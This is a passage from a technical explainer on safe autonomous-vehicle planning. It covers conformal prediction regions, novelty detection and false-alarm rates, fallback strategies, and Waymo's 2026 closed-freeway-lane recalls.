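With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, a miss reduces α_now from 0.1 to 0.055, so the next region is a 94.5% region. Each hit then raises α_now by 0.005, so nine hits return it to 0.1. If misses become more frequent, α_now keeps falling and the regions keep growing, and once α_now reaches zero, the region covers everything.

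This rule needs no assumption about the traffic. Over a long period, the share of misses must approach α, because otherwise α_now would drift without limit. In this example, the share over 1,000 forecasts is within 2 percentage points of 10%.

However, the guarantee does not restrict which forecasts miss. If every tenth van turns and the regions miss every turn, each miss is followed by nine hits. The rule then returns to the same 90% region each time, and the long-run share of misses is exactly as intended.

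The rule also reacts late. A predictor that forecasts five seconds ahead, once per second, makes several more forecasts before it can check the first. It may then take several misses before the regions are large enough. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes most existing methods as slow to adapt and proposes a correction. A larger step size λ makes the rule react faster but the regions less stable. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) runs several versions with different step sizes at once and favours those that have recently done well.

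Adaptive prediction regions are better suited to gradual changes, such as traffic that becomes busier over a season, than to a single dangerous event.

### Planning around the regions

Lindemann and colleagues' 2022 study is a founding work on planning with these regions. Their controller plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again with new forecasts. At each future step, it requires

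distance to the predicted position ≥ safety distance + radius

If the true position is inside the region, the actual distance is at least the safety distance. The proof assumes that a feasible plan always exists and that the robot's movements do not change how others move.

The regions were tested on simulated pedestrians, with 2,000 tracks for training and 2,000 for calibration. They were meant to contain all 20 steps of a track with 95% probability, and they did so for 498 of 500 test tracks, or 99.6%. The excess coverage suggests that the union bound made the regions larger than necessary.

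In a second simulation, a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians. It violated the safety distance in 1 of 100 runs, fewer than the 5 allowed by the theory. But the researchers used the smallest of the radii calculated at different times, and they let the controller relax the distance requirement when it could find no other plan. The proof does not cover these practical changes, so the result is encouraging but not a strict test of the guarantee.

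A region's guarantee also holds only at the times for which it was calibrated. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) notes that coverage at chosen times does not imply coverage between them, or that the robot can respond. With half-second steps, a van at 10 m/s moves 5 m from one region to the next, so a planner also has to check the space between them.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) tested planning in ten simulated environments that moved progressively further from the calibration data. The system measures how fast the surrounding agents are moving sideways. A generative model then produces synthetic prediction errors for that condition, and the system uses them to calculate the prediction region's radius, then adds a robust margin. When the controller planned only once, at the start, fixed calibration led to frequent safety violations. The robust regions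 kept the intended 90% coverage in all ten environments, with almost no violations.

The researchers trained the generative model on five of the environments, and four of the other five lay between them. The experiment therefore shows that synthetic errors can fill gaps between recorded conditions, but it is weak evidence for conditions far outside that range. The system also needs a measurable quantity that captures the change in conditions, and some data to estimate how wrong the synthetic errors are.

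### When the plan changes how others move

When a vehicle starts to leave more room, other road users change their behaviour. This can make the old radius wrong, and correcting it changes the vehicle's behaviour again.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured this in simulations with two and three agents that react to one another. They compared calibrating once with recalibrating repeatedly. In each round of recalibration, the agents drive with the current regions, the system collects new tracks, and the radius moves towards the value calculated from them. A third version also retrained the predictor each round. They counted a run as successful if the main agent reached its goal within 30 seconds and there were no collisions.

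| Agents | Method | Positions outside the region | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two (15% misses allowed) | No regions | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| | Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| | Recalibrated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| | Recalibrated and retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three (10% misses allowed) | No regions | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| | Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
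| | Recalibrated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| | Recalibrated and retrained | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

The single calibration produced regions that were far too large with two agents, which sometimes caused a deadlock. With three agents, the regions missed four times as often as allowed, yet only 2.3% of runs ended in a collision. A low collision rate is poor evidence that the regions are valid, because a miss leads to a collision only if the other agent is also in the way and the planner can't correct in time.

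Prediction regions may not stabilize under repeated recalibration. With three agents, the regions began to change again when Binny and Dixit kept recalibrating without retraining. Their method also collects its data by driving with regions that may not yet be valid.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim to keep the guarantee at every update. They start with a very large radius and limit each reduction by how much it could change the other agents' behaviour:

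new radius ≥ q + κ · |new radius − old radius|

Here q is the radius that the latest tracks support, and the constant κ is an upper limit on how many metres the errors grow per metre of change in the radius. In the quadcopter test, κ was 0.6, the old radius was 8 m and q was 1.31 m. The smallest radius that satisfies the condition is therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.8 m. After five updates, the radius was about 1 m.

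In the simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the predictor was designed to ignore the pedestrian's reaction to the car. Regions from a single calibration had a radius of about 0.54 m, and their coverage fell to nearly zero. The robust regions settled at a radius of about 0.78 m and kept the intended 90% coverage. In the quadcopter test, every method avoided collisions in all runs because the other quadcopters had learned to keep clear and hardly reacted to the changes.

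κ is hard to find on a real road. The simulated pedestrian followed a smooth formula, so a small change in the car's path caused a small change in the pedestrian's. A real driver may wait if a gap is 4 seconds long and go if it is 4.1 seconds, and no modest value of κ covers such a switch.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the approach to teams of robots. It uses each complete mission as one calibration example, so the errors of robots in the same mission can depend on one another.

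### Regions too large to act on

A valid region can be too large to be useful. The 24 m circle from the nuScenes experiment has an area of about 1,800 m², enough to cover every lane of most roads. A planner that has to avoid it may find no path. Lindemann and colleagues had this problem at the simulated junction when they tried to plan the full journey in advance.

The predictor is part of the problem. The guarantee holds for any predictor, but a more accurate one gives smaller regions. A constant-velocity predictor misses every turn, so the 24 m figure is a poor guide to the region size a good learned predictor would need.

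The shape of a prediction region also affects how much space it takes up. Suppose a van at a fork will end up within 2 m of one of two points that are 20 m apart. A single circle that covers both possibilities needs a radius of 12 m and has an area of 452 m², while two circles with a radius of 2 m cover 25 m² in total. Conformal prediction can produce the two circles if the engineer measures each calibration error from the nearest predicted position. Similarly, the usual convex regions waste free space around fixed obstacles with dents, according to *SCORE* (2026).

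Replanning helps most because it lets the vehicle act on the near future, where the regions are small. In one of Long and colleagues' examples, the radius grows from about 1 m after half a second to 27 m after six seconds. How far ahead a vehicle has to plan depends on how quickly it can stop. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², a baggage tractor travelling at 5 m/s stops in one second, while a car at 25 m/s needs five, so the objection is much more serious for fast roads than for an apron. If the regions are too large at the current speed, the vehicle can slow down until it needs only the smaller, earlier ones, provided traffic behind it has room to react.

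## How unfamiliar input is detected and what the system does next

A prediction region calibrated on familiar traffic can lose its guarantee at a new site without any sign. One protection is novelty detection, which flags inputs during operation that are unlike the training data. The system also needs a fallback, a simpler or more cautious behaviour to use when the learned predictor may be unreliable. Current detectors miss many unfamiliar inputs, and when such inputs are rare, most alarms are false, so the fallback has to be reasonably safe even when the alarm is false.

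### Three kinds of score

A detector calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

Some scores measure disagreement among several networks, which is also a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The training data make the networks give similar forecasts in familiar scenes, but not in unfamiliar ones. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one, and all five can still be wrong in the same way.

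Other scores measure density in the predictor's internal features, the list of numbers z that the network computes from a scene before it makes a forecast. The developer fits a probability density p to the features of the training scenes and scores a new scene by

score = −log p(z)

This is cheap, because the predictor computes z anyway, but like distance in a learned layer, it can miss unfamiliar inputs.

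The third kind measures the error on a task whose answer is already known, since the true future isn't available yet. For example, an autoencoder can compress and reconstruct the observed track, and a large reconstruction error suggests that the track is unfamiliar. But the error also depends on how complicated the track is, so a familiar zigzag between parked vans may be harder to reconstruct than a straight track at an unfamiliar speed.

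### CARNOVEL and disagreement about the plan

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of the disagreement method in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* They trained several networks to imitate a driving simulator's autopilot in one town. Each network estimates how likely the autopilot is to drive a given path. They then tested the networks on CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks with features the town lacked, such as roundabouts, hills and turns that aren't right-angled.

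The score is the variance of the networks' log-likelihoods for the path that the car plans to take. It therefore measures disagreement about the car's own plan, not about the scene in general. The planner uses the same numbers. Its worst-case version judges each path by the network that rates it lowest, then picks the path with the best of these ratings. Here is an invented example with three networks:

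| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn in early | −1 | −9 | −6 | −9 | 10.9 |
| Turn in late | −8 | −1 | −7 | −8 | 9.6 |
| Slow down and follow the bend | −3 | −3 | −4 | −4 | 0.2 |

A planner with only network 1 would turn in early, while the worst-case planner slows down.

In CARNOVEL, worst-case planning completed 42% of roundabout trips without an infraction, compared with 20% for a planner that used a single network of the same kind. The figures were 88% and 70% on hills, and 87% and 74% on unusual turns. Worst-case planning still failed on more than half of the roundabout trips. Choosing cautiously among candidate paths helps only if the networks give a good path a reasonably high score.

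To test the warning, Filos and colleagues collected, for each method, 50 scenes that ended in a crash and recorded the score four seconds earlier. Disagreement between networks was a useful warning sign, but the likelihood from a single network was not. Another version of the system handed control to an expert, played by the simulator's autopilot, when disagreement passed a threshold, and then learned from what the expert did. Success rates rose with the number of demonstrations, although the researchers warn that a network updated this way can forget earlier skills.

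### Forecasting the past

Disagreement worked much less well on a large set of real recordings, where De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, obtained better results with a task whose answer is known. Their detector works with an existing predictor and leaves its forecasts unchanged. For tracks with 25 readings over five seconds, the steps are:

1. Freeze the predictor's encoder, the part that turns tracks and the map into features.
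2. Split each observed track into a first part of 12 readings and a second part of 13, and stretch both by interpolation to the 25 readings that the network expects.
3. Train a second decoder to predict the second part from the encoder's features for the first part. The decoder outputs several possible paths, each with a probability and a spread.
4. During operation, make the same prediction for each new track and calculate its loss. The sensors have already recorded the second part, so the true answer is available.
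5. Calculate the gradient of this loss with respect to h, the numbers that enter the decoder's last layer. The size of the gradient is the score:

score = ‖∇_h L_past‖

The gradient measures how steeply the loss would change if the numbers in h changed slightly. A large gradient means that the decoder's internal description of the track is a poor match for what the vehicle did next.

A simplified example with one coordinate shows how the gradient can carry information that the loss lacks. If the decoder predicts a position with a spread of σ and is wrong by e, then, apart from a constant,

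loss = e²/(2σ²) + ln σ

size of the gradient with respect to the predicted position = e/σ²

Suppose the decoder predicts a spread of 2 m for one track and is off by 2 m, then predicts a spread of 0.2 m for another and is off by 0.47 m. The loss is about 1.2 in both cases, but the gradient is 0.5 for the first track and 11.8 for the second. The second track is more suspicious because the decoder predicted a small spread and its error was more than twice that.

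### Results on recorded traffic

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%.

De Vita and colleagues first used Shifts, a dataset of driving scenes from six places. The unfamiliar test scenes either come from Ann Arbor or Tel Aviv, two cities missing from the training data, or have rain, sleet or snow.

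| Score | AUROC on Shifts |
|---|---|
| Filos and colleagues' method, one network | 51.8% to 52.8% |
| Filos and colleagues' method, five networks | 50.9% to 52.1% |
| Density in the features | 56.8% |
| Loss on the second part of the track | 51.0% |
| Gradient of that loss | 71.0% |

Five networks detected unfamiliar input no better than one, and the loss alone was almost useless. The choice of gradient also affected the result. The AUROC was 60.2% when the gradient was taken with respect to the encoder's features instead of the decoder's last layer.

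An AUROC of 71% is weak for a safety alarm. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that gives 5% false alarms catches only 19% of the unfamiliar inputs. Some of the shortfall may come from the labels, which can mark an input as unfamiliar even when it looks like a familiar one. For example, a car driving straight at 10 m/s in Tel Aviv can leave the same track as one in Moscow, which gives a detector little basis for flagging it.

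For the second test, the researchers removed one kind of motion from the first Argoverse dataset and treated it as unfamiliar. The gradient had an AUROC of 70.3% for left turns, 71.3% for right turns and 79.2% for vehicles whose top speed was above the median. Feature density, which takes less compute, reached only 55% to 56% for turns but 70.8% for speed, so it may be adequate for detecting speeds beyond the training range.

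The Argoverse results are less reliable than those on Shifts. They varied more between runs, and the unfamiliar tracks often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. De Vita and colleagues think the networks trained poorly after losing so much data. A detector that flags only high scores would miss unfamiliar tracks with small gradients. To find out whether unfamiliar motion scores higher or lower than familiar motion, a developer needs labelled examples of it, and a new site may not have any.

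### A warning one second before a simulated collision

De Vita and colleagues also used the score to monitor a simulated car controlled by a policy that had learned to drive by trial and error. They trained the detector on 10,000 episodes without a collision, then tested it on 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a collision. In the collision episodes, they measured the score one second before impact.

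| Driving task | Autoencoder | Isolation forest | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Intersection | 64.3% | 67.9% | 96.1% |
| Roundabout | 85.1% | 91.1% | 95.8% |

An isolation forest scores a point by how few random cuts separate it from the rest of the data. The gradient score took 3 to 4 milliseconds to compute, fast enough to run on every input.

These figures are much higher than those on Shifts, probably because the task is easier. One second before a collision, a simulated car is often already moving in a way that no safe episode contains. A warning that late is also of limited use, because a car braking at 5 m/s² can stop within one second only if it is travelling at 5 m/s or less.

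### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong forecasts

A predictor can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one.

| | Forecast is right | Forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A car follows a straight road at an ordinary speed | A driver fails to stop for a waiting pedestrian, although most recorded drivers stopped |
| Unfamiliar input | A car drives straight at 21 m/s, just above the fastest recording | A car brakes from 25 m/s, but the recordings end at 15 m/s |

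A planner needs to know which forecasts are wrong, and a detector that only identifies unfamiliar inputs can miss most of them. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the predictor is wrong on half of those and on 1% of the familiar inputs. It then makes 50 wrong forecasts on unfamiliar inputs and 999 on familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector would flag only about 5% of the wrong forecasts.

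The tests on Shifts and Argoverse label scenes by city, weather or manoeuvre, not by the size of the forecast error, so they measure only how well a score separates those groups of scenes. Software can catch wrong forecasts in both unfamiliar and familiar situations by comparing each forecast with the vehicle's actual path over the next second or two. This works even when local drivers behave differently in a familiar situation, but it gives no warning until the vehicle has begun to depart from the forecast.

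### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 inputs:

- 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are familiar, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are true, or about 2%. The general formula is

share of true alarms = r·d / [r·d + (1 − r)·f]

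where r is the share of unfamiliar inputs, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be true at the same detection rate, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Assuming the same normal curves as before, the AUROC of 96.1% measured at the simulated intersection corresponds to catching 80% of collisions, with false alarms in 5% of the episodes without one. In the test, where half of the episodes ended in a collision, 94% of alarms would be correct. If one episode in 1,000 ended in a collision, 1.6% of alarms would be correct.

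A moving vehicle checks its surroundings many times per second. At ten inputs per second, a 5% false-alarm rate produces, on average, one false alarm every two seconds for each agent the system monitors, or ten per second for 20 agents.

### Requiring repeated alarms

One remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. If alarms on successive inputs were independent, familiar inputs would trigger three in a row with probability 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. A lasting unfamiliar situation would still do so with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. The share of alarms that are true would rise from 2% to 87%.

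However, successive inputs are far from independent. With five seconds of history at ten readings per second, two successive inputs share 49 of their 50 readings, so whatever caused one false alarm will probably cause the next. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of repeating, three in a row occur on 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 4% of familiar inputs, and the share of alarms that are true remains about 2%. Inputs must be at least five seconds apart to share no readings, which is too long to wait in traffic.

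A running total responds to both the size of the scores and how long they last:

total_new = max(0, total_old + score − k)

The system raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit. Suppose scores are normally about 1, k is 2 and the limit is 4. A single faulty reading with a score of 5 raises the total from zero to 3, and the total then falls back to zero as normal scores return. Three successive scores of 3.5 raise it from zero to 4.5 and trigger the alarm. This filtering prevents alarms from brief glitches, but not from a van that follows an unusual yet harmless track for ten seconds.

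### Alarms that affect the plan

A system can also ignore alarms that make no difference to what it does next. On the apron, an unfamiliar van matters to the baggage tractor only if the van could reach the tractor's planned path before the tractor passes or stops. If 5% of vans could do so, the tractor has to react to a false alarm on 0.25% of inputs instead of 5%.

If unfamiliar vans are no more likely than others to be near the path, the share of alarms that are true stays at about 2%, so this filter only reduces the number of unnecessary reactions.

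Another test is to run the planner twice, once with the learned forecast and once with a constant-velocity forecast. If both runs produce the same action, it doesn't matter which forecast is better. If one run produces "go" and the other "wait", the system can choose the cautious action. This test also catches some wrong forecasts for familiar inputs. It fails when both forecasts are wrong in the same way, for example when both predict that a van will keep moving and it stops.

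Filos and colleagues' score takes the plan into account because it measures disagreement among the networks about the car's planned path. But the networks can agree about a dangerous plan, so a low score doesn't mean the plan is safe.

### Switching to constant velocity

The simplest fallback replaces the learned forecast with a constant-velocity one. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network, the router, to choose between the two. The router receives both forecasts for a scene and learns to give a higher score to the one that turned out closer to the actual trajectory. The router trains alongside the predictor, so its examples include the predictor's poor early forecasts as well as its later, better ones.

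The router therefore evaluates the forecasts rather than detecting unfamiliar input. The researchers compared it with a switch that used constant velocity whenever three copies of the MTR network disagreed by more than a threshold. They tested both on a dataset not used to train the networks. The table shows the final error for the best of six forecasts (constant velocity produces only one).

| Method | Argoverse scenes, trained on Waymo | Waymo scenes, trained on Argoverse |
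|---|---|---|
| MTR alone | 12.88 m | 9.79 m |
| Constant velocity alone | 8.04 m | 16.64 m |
| Switch based on disagreement | 9.98 m | 14.97 m |
| Switch based on the router | 7.14 m | 8.38 m |
| MTR trained on the test dataset | 0.84 m | 1.53 m |

The router was more accurate than either forecast alone in both directions. On Argoverse scenes, its error was 45% lower than MTR's and 11% lower than constant velocity's. On Waymo scenes, its error was 14% lower than MTR's. Replacing MTR with Wayformer gave almost the same results. The disagreement switch was worse than constant velocity alone on Argoverse scenes and worse than MTR alone on Waymo scenes, so it often switched at the wrong time.

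A router can only choose between the forecasts it receives, so when both are bad, its output is bad too. On Argoverse scenes, the router's error was still more than eight times that of a network trained on Argoverse. Li and colleagues found that on entirely familiar scenes, the router was slightly less accurate than MTR alone because it sometimes rejected a good forecast.

The size of the gains may not carry over to other systems. After training on Waymo, MTR's error on Argoverse scenes was 15 times that of the network trained on Argoverse. In the UniTraj tests, which used the newer Argoverse 2, MTR's score was only 75% worse. A mismatch in how the researchers converted the data may explain part of this difference. If so, correcting it would help MTR transfer better and make the gains from the router smaller.

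### When constant velocity is also unsafe

On Waymo scenes, constant velocity missed the true end point in 90% of cases, compared with 74% for the transferred MTR. Switching to constant velocity after every alarm in these scenes would have made the forecasts worse.

A constant-velocity forecast fails most clearly where the road or the driver's intention changes the motion. For a car following a bend with a 50 m radius at 10 m/s, the forecast is off by 8.9 m after three seconds, which is more than two lane widths. For a van waiting to pull out, the predicted position stays fixed, so if the van accelerates at 2 m/s², the forecast is off by 9 m after three seconds.

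The forecast also depends entirely on the measured velocity. Suppose the software calculates velocity from two positions measured 0.1 seconds apart, and each position is wrong by 0.3 m, in opposite directions. The velocity is then wrong by 6 m/s, and the forecast is off by 30 m after five seconds. If bad measurements made the input look unfamiliar, they can ruin the fallback too. Averaging over more readings reduces the error but makes the forecast slower to respond to braking.

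Frequent switching can also make a predicted path jump back and forth. This happens when, for example, the learned forecast shows a van turning, the constant-velocity forecast shows it going straight, and the detector's score hovers around its threshold. Setting a higher threshold for entering the fallback than for leaving it prevents most of this switching.

### Planning against every reachable position

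A planner can avoid relying on any single forecast by keeping clear of every position that another vehicle could physically reach. If a vehicle at position p has velocity v and can't accelerate, brake or turn with more than a m/s² in total, its position p_h after h seconds satisfies

‖p_h − (p + h·v)‖ ≤ ½ · a · h²

The vehicle is therefore within a circle around its constant-velocity position. This bound needs no training data and holds for any driver, provided that the measurements and the acceleration limit a are correct. For example, it would have covered the pickup towed at an angle in Phoenix.

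The circle's radius grows with the square of time, so how useful the circle is depends on how quickly the system's own vehicle can stop. The table assumes this vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² without delay and that a is 7 m/s² for other vehicles.

| Own speed | Time to stop | Own stopping distance | Radius of the other vehicle's circle by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.2 m | 0.3 m |
| 5 m/s | 1 s | 2.5 m | 3.5 m |
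| 11 m/s | 2.2 s | 12.1 m | 16.9 m |
| 25 m/s | 5 s | 62.5 m | 87.5 m |

At walking pace, the baggage tractor can easily keep clear of every reachable position until it has stopped. At 25 m/s, the circle of reachable positions covers the whole road. Even at moderate speeds, the method rules out ordinary driving on a two-way road. An oncoming car 2 m to the side can cross that gap in 0.9 seconds by accelerating sideways at 5 m/s², so the planner would have to stop for every oncoming car.

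Developers can shrink the circle by assuming that drivers stay in their lanes and don't reverse. The result then depends on driver behavior as well as physics, and it fails when someone violates one of these assumptions, as when a speeding driver left a turning lane and hit a Cruise car in 2022.

A less restrictive requirement is that the vehicle can always stop before it meets any circle. It may follow the learned forecast for the next moment as long as it will still be able to stop in time, and it brakes if it is about to lose that ability. This limits the harm a wrong forecast can cause, but other vehicles can still hit the vehicle once it has stopped.

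### Slowing, stopping and handing over

Slowing down is often the best first response to an alarm because it gives the system more time to observe, shortens the stopping distance and lets the planner rely on the nearer, more accurate part of each forecast. On an apron, it also has few drawbacks.

Hard braking carries a risk of its own, as in the San Francisco collision in which a motorcycle ran into a Zoox vehicle that had braked for a false alarm. If a share q of alarms is true, braking reduces the expected harm only if

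q · (harm prevented by a justified stop) > (1 − q) · (harm caused by a needless stop)

If 2% of alarms are true, a response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents after a true alarm is at least about 50 times the harm it causes after a false one. A gentle reduction in speed near a person may meet that condition, but an emergency stop with a truck close behind is unlikely to. A system can therefore respond in stages, leaving a larger gap after one alarm, slowing if the alarm persists and stopping only if a conflict is possible.

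A vehicle also needs a suitable place to stop. Stopping is usually safe in a marked bay on an apron, but not on a taxiway in front of an aircraft or in a freeway lane.

Handing control to a person works only if that person is ready. At 25 m/s, a car covers 100 m in the four seconds over which Filos and colleagues looked for a warning. A person who receives 50 false alarms for every true one may also start ignoring them. A driverless car has to reach a safe state by itself before a remote assistant can help.

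A system can detect a hazard and still respond too weakly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slow down without stopping. While Waymo developed a permanent remedy, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, all affected vehicles had this interim update by April 20, 2026.

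### Restricting where the vehicle may go

The most drastic fallback is to remove conditions from the operating domain, for example by tightening weather limits. The vehicle then only has to check its location, the weather or the road's speed limit, rather than recognise each dangerous input.

In one practical example, Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026, and Waymo or its regulator responded each time by taking cars off freeways. According to the first recall filing, the cars failed to recognise construction zones, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the second filing as referring to cars improperly recognising closed lanes and failing to avoid them. These events were not reported as a trajectory-prediction fault.

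| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into construction zones in Phoenix, past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricts freeway driving. |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| June 25 | Freeway service begins to resume with new software. |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane events. |
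| November 9 | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones. |
| November 11 | A California order bars Waymo from the state's freeways. |
| November 17 | The order becomes public, and Waymo confirms a halt on freeways across the US. |
| November 19 | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed lanes. |

The events up to June come from Waymo's first filing. The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also expanded remote assistance for cars that entered a zone anyway. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports the October and November counts from the second filing. Wilkins adds that on November 6, three days before the last event, Waymo had updated its software to reduce exposure to closed lanes.

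Accounts differ on the date of that event, in which three cars entered a closure on Route 101. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives November 5. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, says it happened the week before, which fits the filing's date of November 9.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited the repeated entries into construction zones and, according to KQED, an incident in which a Waymo car appeared to try to get around a police traffic break (officers slowing all lanes at once). The order covers only California, but *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo also restricted freeway driving elsewhere while it evaluated its performance. *Waymo pauses all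 US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the freeway service areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Service on other streets continued.

The closed-lane events caused no reported collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall, so it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. On the same day, it filed a second recall over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand, and it had already completed the software update for that problem.

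Waymo excluded whole freeways although the problem was closed lanes. A rule against entering closed lanes doesn't help if the car fails to recognise them, but freeways are on the map, so the car can reliably avoid them. A restriction therefore has to follow a boundary the system can detect, even if this excludes many places where the system would have worked well. On the apron, for instance, a ban on driving in the cargo area is much easier to enforce than a ban on driving near unusual vehicles.

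Someone outside the vehicle can also set the boundary. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes temporary zones that autonomous vehicles may not enter during a public safety incident and must leave if they are already inside. This works only for events that someone has reported, so it would miss a lane that a crew closed a minute ago.

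Lifting a restriction requires evidence that a software update has solved the problem. Waymo counted 13 entries before its June update and 11 closed-lane events in the autumn. Without the distance driven in each period, these counts don't show whether the rate fell. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back on California's freeways, and it has given no date for a decision.
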